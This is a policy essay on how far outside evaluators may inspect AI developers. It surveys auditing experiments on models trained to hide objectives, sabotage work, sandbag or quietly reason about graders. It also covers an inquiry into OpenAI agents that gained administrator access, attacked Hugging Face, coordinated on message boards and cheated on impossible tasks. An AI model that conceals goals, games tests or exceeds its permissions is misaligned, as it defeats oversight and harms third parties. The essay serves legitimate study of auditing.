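The objective concerned reward models, programs that score an AI model's answers during training. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing about fifty supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. The resulting chatbot had dozens of odd habits, including asking for tips, that all served the same hidden objective.

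Three of the four teams found the motive. The team that failed could only query the model through an API, while the successful teams had its weights and training data. However, only one team lacked inside access, and the game could not show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

Later versions of the game help separate the two. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI agents that replayed it with access to the model's internals and training data. A single agent won 13 percent of the time and often lost because it fixed on an early theory. Combining the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42 percent. Both the tools for reading internals and the search through training data were key to winning.

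Auditors relied less on training data when they had the natural language autoencoders described earlier, which put activations into words. According to Anthropic, earlier tools had helped mainly by leading auditors back to the incriminating training documents. Auditors with the new tool sometimes succeeded without access to those documents, though they still failed more than eight times in ten. Even occasional success matters because a real fault may have no identifiable document behind it.

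Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama, an open-weight model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025). After they trained it to resist questioning, questioners got almost nothing out of it, even when they already knew the secret. Inside the model, the researchers found a feature that became active whenever the model exploited one of the biases, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason. But the feature also responded to chemistry, as expected when features overlap, and the researchers did not run a new auditing game to test whether auditors would have understood it.

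### When questions work better

A larger comparison gives less support to deep access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models built from Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, one of the investigator's guesses was right 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without using the model's internals. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but made results worse on others. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than about 2 percentage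 points.

One reason is that the agent often failed to use good evidence. On a model that was hostile to AI regulation, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat and in 8 of 16 after a sparse autoencoder showed it features about government and regulation. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the same kind of tool pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's best models, so a better investigator might get more from the same tools.

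*AuditBench* doesn't show that a chat window gives inspectors enough access. Most chat windows don't let users make a model continue raw text, so an authorisation would have to explicitly permit inspectors to do so.

Outputs can also be enough when a model does little to hide its fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three Claude-based models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Using about 2,100 test transcripts per model, a human auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. The automated summary caught only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the other two. The auditor found those by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An inspector allowed to see totals but no transcripts would probably have missed two of the three saboteurs.

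### Faults nobody has thought of

Some faults do not show in a model's output. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used natural language autoencoders and found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about how a grader would judge it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) notes that the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model's output did not acknowledge it.

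Anthropic found something similar in tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16 percent of cases, the tool's descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test, although the model never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 percent in real conversations. If the descriptions are right, an inspector who read only the replies could conclude that the model was safe when it was behaving well only because it suspected a test.

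Narrow access can make this problem worse by making tests less realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor material from real deployments, including system prompts, tool definitions and code. On their measure, its test conversations then passed for real ones 32.8 percent of the time, up from 4.6 percent. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the unrealistic tests had not misled the researchers in that case, but an inspector would need the realistic tests to find that out.

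This is a problem for purpose-limited authorisation. If a fault has no outward sign, applicants cannot give evidence of it when they ask to look for it. Even a visible sign, such as too much chocolate in a model's recipes, may seem too trivial for an approver to open the model's training data.

The usual reply is that an inspection doesn't need suspicion. After *Camara* and *Barlow's*, a housing or factory inspector can rely on a neutral plan, and an AI inspector could do the same. For example, the inspector might state that Larch 3 is due for its six-monthly check, and the plan might require a random sample of 3,000 transcripts from internal use, with their activations. That sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one transcript in a thousand, but only a 0.3 percent chance if the fault affects one in a million. The plan would therefore also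 need a way to pick out unusual cases.

A neutral plan answers only half of the objection. It removes the need for suspicion, but inspectors must still know what to look for. A checklist that covered flattery, false citations and hacking would not have led anyone to a model's preoccupation with its grader. The plan therefore also needs time for general reading, in which inspectors may apply a broad tool to the sample and note anything strange, and a quick way to follow up what they find. Brundage and colleagues want access to be in proportion to an audit's scope, but they also want auditors to be able to adjust that scope as problems emerge.

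Letting inspectors read a fixed sample without limiting what they look for adds a small amount of standing access to a scoped authorisation. They would catch fewer surprises than a resident evaluator with unrestricted access to the company, because they could catch only those in the sample. They would also end up with far less unrelated material.

### Fifty false alarms

An inspector who runs more tests on a model should expect more false alarms. If the model has no faults and each of 1,000 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the inspector should expect about 50. In practice, the tests aren't independent, because many of them use the same activations. The average is still 50, but the alarms come in clusters, so one faultless model might set off 10 and another 200.

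Real faults are easily lost among many false alarms. Suppose a model has ten faults, and the test for each has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The inspector would get about 58 alarms, only 8 of them real.

Evidence from AI audits suggests false alarms are a problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the auditors' first attempt flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. *AuditBench* can't measure false alarms well, because its agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

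Under a stricter standard, inspectors raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested AI auditors on models that might have been retrained for harmful purposes. A single audit caught 5.6 percent of the harmful models when no false alarms were allowed, 20.3 percent when 1 percent of harmless models could be flagged by mistake, and 40.4 percent when 5 percent could. Combining several audits of each model worked much better than relaxing the standard, and caught 49.4 percent with no false alarms.

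Stating the question first, as in the Larch 3 authorisation, reduces false alarms only if it keeps the list of tests short. An inspector who specified 1,000 tests in advance would still expect 50 false alarms.

The other remedy is to confirm each alarm on fresh data. The inspector in the example could repeat the 58 tests that gave an alarm, using transcripts that were not used in the first search. About 47 of the 50 false alarms should disappear, and 6 of the 8 real faults should show up again. That leaves about 9 alarms, most of them real, but the inspector would miss 2 real faults. Repeating the tests on the old transcripts would not expose the false alarms, because the chance patterns that caused them would still be there.

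Repeating a test on fresh data can rule out a chance result, but it won't fix a flaw in the test. A probe that misclassifies fiction as lying will do the same with new fiction. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check what their tool suggested, such as changing the prompt or inspecting the training data. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

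Neither remedy requires narrow access. An evaluator with standing access could search January's logs for anything odd, write down a precise claim and test it on February's. The danger of false alarms is therefore a good reason to restrict what inspectors may announce as a finding, but a weaker reason to restrict what they may look at. Scoped authorisations do have one practical advantage, because they record the question before anyone knows the answer. An evaluator with standing access would keep such a record only by choice or if the access agreement required it.

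### Matching the scope to the question

The experiments support different permissions for different questions, and some of the support is thin.

| Question | Scope the evidence supports | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Outputs only, with thousands of queries | Tiny classifiers and a single measure of fairness |
| Did the developer return the model's real answers? | Internal layers, or control over the computer that runs the model | Tiny classifiers |
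| Does the model tell a known kind of lie? | One late layer, with many examples of that kind of lie | Mostly lies told on instruction |
| Does the model openly sabotage work? | Outputs, with people reading the worst transcripts | Three planted saboteurs that did not try to evade the audit |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Varied questioning first, then activations and training data | Results differ with the way the objective was planted |
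| Is anything else wrong? | General reading of a random sample, with confirmation on fresh data | No direct test |

The classifiers are the weakest guide to frontier models. Each took five numbers as input and, judging by its layer sizes, had 865 weights. Its last hidden layer contained only eight numbers, which helps explain why details of the input were lost. By contrast, Nikolaou and colleagues showed that every layer of a standard language model preserves the whole prompt, so a late layer might expose a swapped answer as well as an early one. But whatever the size of the model, an answer alone cannot show where it came from.

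The open-weight models are closer to frontier systems, but greater capability can make internal access either more or less useful to an inspector. Bazzani and Mossing built audit tests around Qwen3-8B, a small model that could not reliably name the native language of an essay's writer when asked, but did better when it read descriptions of its own activations. Claude Opus 4.8 could often name the language from the essay alone, so an inspector had much less to gain from looking inside. A stronger model may also be better at recognising tests and hiding what it knows, which would make looking inside more valuable. Experiments on Llama and Qwen cannot show which effect is larger in a frontier model.

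Nearly all these experiments also used faults planted by researchers. Retraining a model to have one odd habit tends to leave clear traces inside it, which may make the habit easier to find than a fault that developed gradually over months of training. Researchers can calculate how often an audit misses a planted fault only because they know it is there. For accidental faults, the nearest substitute is to keep records of past audits. When someone later discovers a fault, the evaluators can check whether their permission had covered the evidence and whether they had overlooked it.

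## Who should set the scope?

American courts still follow Lord Mansfield's principle that a magistrate, not the officer who carries out a search, should decide how far it goes. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected a warrant to search a murder suspect's car because the state attorney general had issued it while leading the investigation.

In the AI investigations of 2026, the company under inspection set the scope or negotiated it with the evaluators, and no neutral party filled the magistrate's role. Mansfield feared that officers would search too much, but a company that helps write the terms of its own inspection may let inspectors see too little. The closest legal comparison is a search by consent. If a householder lets the police search only one room, nobody should treat their report as evidence about the rest of the house.

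### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows in detail how such terms work, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets them out alongside the findings. On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to look into seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
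2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and if so, how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble those in a general guide to such investigations that METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the answer helped the company because it put part of the blame on the test. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was fair, since other developers who use the test need to know this, but a company that can add questions to an investigation can also exclude them.

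OpenAI also set the inquiry's dates. The period began on 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to an internal software server, and ended on 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Hugging Face's account and the agents' transcripts support the end date. The investigators could not check the start date because doing so was out of scope. Agents had been using improvised message boards since at least May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither.

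The agreement left out three topics from METR's guide: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators did not examine whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. They also could not vouch for OpenAI's report on the incident, which drew partly on their work but was not shown to them before publication.

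Readers therefore learn a lot about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them or whether it could happen again. A regulator would probably have started with those last two questions.

### What the later visits added

OpenAI originally planned for the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, to spend two days at its offices. It then invited them back twice, on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August.

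For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection helps to reconstruct an attack, but it is a poor guide to how many agents took part or what the rest were doing. The investigators raised questions about the selection in their first private report and noted in their second that the data was still incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a much simpler search for any agent that had dealt with the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total, all with raw chains of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

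The investigators could now test how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. They also corrected a basic mistake on the third visit, when they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an important agent. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects.

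If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, the public would have received an account based on about a fifth of the transcripts, with that mistake still in it. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits. But the investigators could return only because OpenAI chose to invite them, and a less confident company might have decided that two days were enough.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI in other ways. They could not search its systems and had to request each set of data. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and withdrawn from its own researchers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. METR warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent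 whose transcript it was reading, and that the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. A neutral approver might have asked for another developer's model to check a sample, although OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to object.

### Goodwill as a condition of access

The investigators defend these compromises in a footnote. METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that this affected their judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They stand by their conclusions and think the exercise set a strong precedent.

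This defence has considerable merit. OpenAI had no evident legal duty to let outsiders in, but it did so nine days after it found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, while its staff were still working out what had happened. If METR had insisted on examining the company's safeguards, there might have been no outside inquiry.

Critics reply that an evaluator in this position cannot act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence and staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standards of independence for accountants.

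Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan to embed METR at Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and its findings have sometimes embarrassed them. Gyges's point about revocable authority is harder to answer, and it applies to the OpenAI inquiry as much as to the Anthropic plan. The investigators' footnote supports it by showing that they were thinking about future invitations while deciding how to word their findings.

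A company can also grant access to one inspector and refuse it to another. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Three days later, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

### Looking and telling

An inspection agreement has one scope for what inspectors may see and another for what they may report and to whom. A warrant deals mainly with what police may see, since police who find evidence normally describe it in open court. AI companies under inspection have usually controlled both what inspectors may see and what they may report.

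At OpenAI, the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their inquiry, but the company could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to METR, the redactions removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

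Anthropic gave METR wider access but then cut far more from what METR could publish. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

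METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions without most of the best evidence for them.

METR's access to the private version of an Anthropic risk report shows the value of wider access. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section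 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public report would have had much less reason to doubt Anthropic's wording. Anthropic had the power to redact this comparison but did not.

The redactions still make it hard for readers to judge METR's findings. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models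 are. Outsiders cannot weigh the rest of the evidence for themselves, and METR notes that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are missing. Any access agreement should include this right, because without it a company could remove the main evidence for a finding and leave the report looking complete.

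### A dispute over the missing evidence

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the evidence could help rival developers. This reason is partly about safety, since Amodei fears that AI is already advancing too fast. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its rivals. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Anthropic was preparing at the time for what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Nobody outside the arrangement can tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor.

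On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of the report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December (White 2026). She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off" that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

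Byrne's request is reasonable, because an evaluator can tell some people more than others. It might give the public one version, a regulator or parliamentary committee a fuller one, and a second evaluator the complete evidence to check the work. A parliamentary committee might leak, and few of its members could assess raw training data. A second evaluator would be better placed to verify METR's conclusions, but could not hold the company to account as Parliament can.

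The newer agreements give evaluators more freedom to publish:

| Arrangement | Scope of looking | Scope of telling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident inquiry, July and August 2026 | Seven questions, fixed dates and the data OpenAI supplied | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| METR's study at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Broad access to records and staff on one subject, though Anthropic could decline requests | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say so |
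| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | No company veto, and redactions only in narrow categories |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in November 2026 | An agreed scope for each of four organisations | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Delaying a finding can matter as much as redacting it. If an assessor finds a fault in a model that OpenAI plans to release in three weeks, a month's delay would mean the public learns of it only after the release.

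In the two completed studies, OpenAI gave narrow access but allowed a fairly full published account, while Anthropic gave broad access but allowed much less detail to be published. Two cases prove little, but the pattern makes sense because an inspector who sees more secrets has more to leave out. A company could therefore advertise generous access and still give the public almost nothing to check. Anthropic's newer terms, which limit redactions to narrow categories, will be a good test of whether broad access and full publication are compatible.

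### Court, regulator or panel

A neutral approver would settle what evaluators may see and rule on disputed redactions. The main candidates are a court, a regulator and an independent panel. None has a track record with AI models, so the case for each depends on how similar bodies work elsewhere.

Courts are the most independent option, and judges already issue warrants and sometimes read disputed documents in private to decide whether a party may withhold them. A US federal judge can approve a warrant quickly, over the telephone, although a contested case may take months. The courts' main weakness is their lack of technical expertise. A judge asked to approve the Larch 3 audit would struggle to say whether 12,000 queries were too many or whether the evaluator needed the February build, though a technical adviser would help. Courts also normally have no part in a voluntary agreement, such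 as METR's with Anthropic, unless one side sues the other.

A regulator could employ people who understand the models and compare requests across companies. But if its own staff also carry out the inspections, it has the same conflict of interest as the attorney general in *Coolidge*. The European Commission is in this position under the AI Act. EU competition law partly addresses this conflict with a hearing officer, who works outside the investigating department and rules on disputes over business secrets. The AI Office could use a similar officer. Speed would depend on staffing, and the Commission's handling of the Hugging Face breach gives little confidence that it would act quickly.

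A regulator also needs independence from the industry. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, raised the case of Matt Clifford in a letter (House of Commons, 2026). Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA does not approve inspections, but an AI regulator would recruit from the same small circle of people.

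An independent panel of specialists would probably have the most expertise, and it would fit the warrant tradition better than it may seem to. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed court clerks who were not lawyers to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. The Court required only that the clerks be neutral and able to judge probable cause.

The panel's independence would depend on who appointed and paid its members. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the Supreme Court objected to a system in which a justice of the peace received $5 for each search warrant he issued and nothing for those he refused. A panel that evaluators paid for each approval would have a similar incentive to approve requests, while one that a developer could dismiss would have an incentive to refuse them. A levy on all large developers, fixed terms of office and random assignment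 of cases would avoid both problems. Panel members could also meet Anthropic's standard for its evaluators, which rules out shareholdings in the company and financial or operational dependence on it, though social ties would be harder to exclude.

| Approver | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Hours for a simple warrant, possibly months for a dispute | Low without an adviser | High |
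| Regulator | Depends on staffing | High if it can recruit | Low if it approves its own requests |
| Independent panel | Days, if one member is always on duty | High | Depends on appointment and funding |

The choice of approver should therefore depend on whether the company consents to the inspection. When a government wants to inspect an unwilling company, the regulator should apply to a court, which should set the limits with technical advice. The regulator should then enforce the court's decision. For voluntary agreements, a panel is the better choice, and companies could use one without waiting for legislation. An access agreement could name the panel, just as commercial contracts often name an arbitrator to settle disputes.

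The investigators at OpenAI started work on the evening of the day they agreed terms. A panel could not have acted that quickly, but the inquiry could have begun on OpenAI's terms while the panel considered whether to widen them. Within a few days, the panel might have extended the scope to the weeks before 26 June, or to the question of how training had produced the behaviour. It might also have refused to extend it, perhaps because OpenAI's staff were still dealing with the breach and had no time to collect more data. The investigators could then have published the refusal and the panel's reasons.

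In the dispute over METR's study, a panel would have read the full text and compared each redaction with Anthropic's reason for it. It could have restored passages that would not help a competitor and told Parliament how much of the remaining redacted text was sensitive. Anthropic would have had to trust the panel with its secrets, as it already trusts six people from METR.

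## Whose information does open-ended access expose?

A developer that lets evaluators read its files risks exposing its own secrets, and it can decide whether that risk is worthwhile. But its logs also contain users' private questions, and its weights may contain text by people who have never dealt with the company. These users and writers have no say in the access agreement and will probably never hear of it.

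### What a developer stands to lose

Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and training methods fit this definition. A developer can show a secret to an evaluator who has promised confidentiality without losing legal protection, but the protection ends if the secret becomes public.

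Training methods are harder to guard than weights. A download limit can stop an evaluator from taking the weights, but it can't stop them from remembering that a certain mix of data greatly improved a model's mathematics when they later inspect a competitor. The only reliable protection is to keep the evaluator from learning the method at all, which a stated scope can do. For example, someone testing for false medical reassurance does not need to know how the developer taught its model mathematics.

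Companies can't rely much on a right to privacy. In *Morton Salt* (1950), a case about demands for business records, the Supreme Court said corporations have "no equality with individuals" in their right to privacy. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), it held that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for "personal privacy" doesn't cover companies, though a separate exemption covers trade secrets.

Property law gives developers more protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when a federal agency planned to use and disclose its research data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government must pay for if it takes them. Monsanto's claim depended largely on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when the company submitted each set of data. An AI inspection statute that guaranteed confidentiality would therefore give developers a guarantee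 they could later enforce. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret also commits a crime, but private evaluators are bound to secrecy mainly by their contracts.

### Evaluators as targets

An evaluator can keep all its promises and still have secrets stolen. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server, behind a web application in which a fault had silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key (a password that lets software use a model), and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The extra use did not stand out because METR's own tests regularly produced heavy traffic.

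In May, hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database that was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models but mistakenly held some sensitive data too. The hackers tried this entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. An independent researcher reported the flaw.

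The researcher's narrow permissions limited the damage in March. They did not cover sensitive models or data, so the stolen key worked only on public models. Narrow permissions would not have helped in May, because the sensitive data was in the wrong place. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, shortened the life of its passwords and keys, and hired a head of security.

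METR is an attractive target for thieves because it may hold keys to unreleased models, or to models without their usual safeguards, and details of how developers train their models. Its *Frontier Risk Report* drew on access to four developers' internal models, so a thief who broke into such an evaluator might find several companies' secrets in one place.

Each additional organisation that holds a secret increases the risk of a breach. If ten evaluators each had a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18 percent. A 2024 RAND study of weight security advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Inspections on the developer's own computers can be done without putting copies elsewhere, but each new inspector adds to the number of people with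 access.

Developers already accept similar risks for commercial reasons. In April, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected testers because of its hacking capabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the release, and that the company said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location partly from information stolen from another AI company. The group could use the model, which is less serious than having its weights. A company that gives contractors this much access can reasonably ask evaluators for good security, but it can't treat evaluators as a unique danger.

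### What *Chatrie* decided about users' records

Users have a stronger claim to privacy than companies, and the U.S. Supreme Court strengthened it on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case began in May 2019, when a gunman took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, but the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were near a place at a certain time.

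Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The warrant set out three steps. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-metre radius. Police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

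The Court held, by six votes to three, that police had carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government argued that two hours of data revealed little, and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. The second argument relied on the "third-party doctrine", a rule from the 1970s under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank.

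Justice Elena Kagan rejected both arguments. She wrote that the amendment applies regardless of how much the government learns, and that people don't truly "share" their movements with Google just by using an ordinary phone service. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property, because he considered the location records Chatrie's own.

The majority did not decide whether the warrant was particular enough and sent that question back to the federal appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant did not say how police should choose which users to examine more closely. Police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list exposed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

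Jackson's objection applies directly to standing access, which also lets an inspector start with a broad collection and decide alone whose records to examine next. A developer might insist on a shorter list, as Google did, but it would have less reason to defend its users against a regulator that could fine it.

### Could the ruling cover chatbot logs?

Suppose a federal regulator investigating the ibuprofen answer demands, without a warrant, that the developer hand over 200,000 conversations about medicines. Users would have a good argument that this was a search. Kagan compared location records to emails, documents and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even though Google stores them. A conversation about blood pressure tablets is at least as private as a calendar. The EFF, a digital rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and argues that the government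 needs a warrant to read one.

*Chatrie* is still a case about location. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, warn lawyers not to rely on it alone. They suggest combining it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails.

The government's best reply is that people who type questions into a chatbot want the company's system to use what they type. This matters because Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as making privacy protection depend on how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it so that the company could use it. But wanting software to answer a question does not mean wanting an official to read it. Google's system also used people's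 locations to give them traffic updates and recommendations, and this did not defeat their claim to privacy.

Privacy policies give the government another argument. The National Law Review describes a ruling that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's chats with an AI system, partly because the company's policy allowed it to train on chats and disclose them to the authorities, so the defendant could not expect confidentiality. But privilege is a separate legal question, and the majority in *Chatrie* found a search even though, as Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in his dissent, Google had also told users it might share their location with the police.

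A court would therefore probably treat the demand for 200,000 conversations as a search. No federal court appeared to have settled the question by May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), and in July Suarez and Mieczkowski still called the law unsettled.

Even so, the regulator might not need the kind of warrant police use. *Chatrie* discusses searches for evidence of a crime, and an inspector checking whether a company follows the rules may rely on the looser doctrine for inspections. But that doctrine gives people a chance to object. Camara could turn the housing inspector away, but a chatbot user wouldn't know that an inspector had visited the developer. The Stored Communications Act, which governs when providers must give the government their customers' messages, may be another obstacle. It requires a warrant for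 some content, and its warrants follow criminal procedure, which is poorly suited to a safety regulator.

The number of people a demand covers also matters. In June, a judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of one man accused of securities fraud. A demand for everyone's conversations about medicines looks more like a "reverse" search, in which investigators start with a topic or place and look for the people connected to it. Federal investigators obtained a warrant for such a search in September 2025. They knew a suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the user who had asked that question.

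Courts disagree about reverse searches. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that a geofence warrant amounted to a general warrant. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Colorado's highest court required a warrant for a search for everyone who had looked up certain words online, while Pennsylvania's did not. The Sherlock Holmes warrant was at least limited to an unusual question and an approximate date, whereas a search for everyone who asked about ibuprofen would cover a common question with no date limit. Unlike the police, however, a safety regulator can usually do its work without learning who the users are.

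### Watching the data centres

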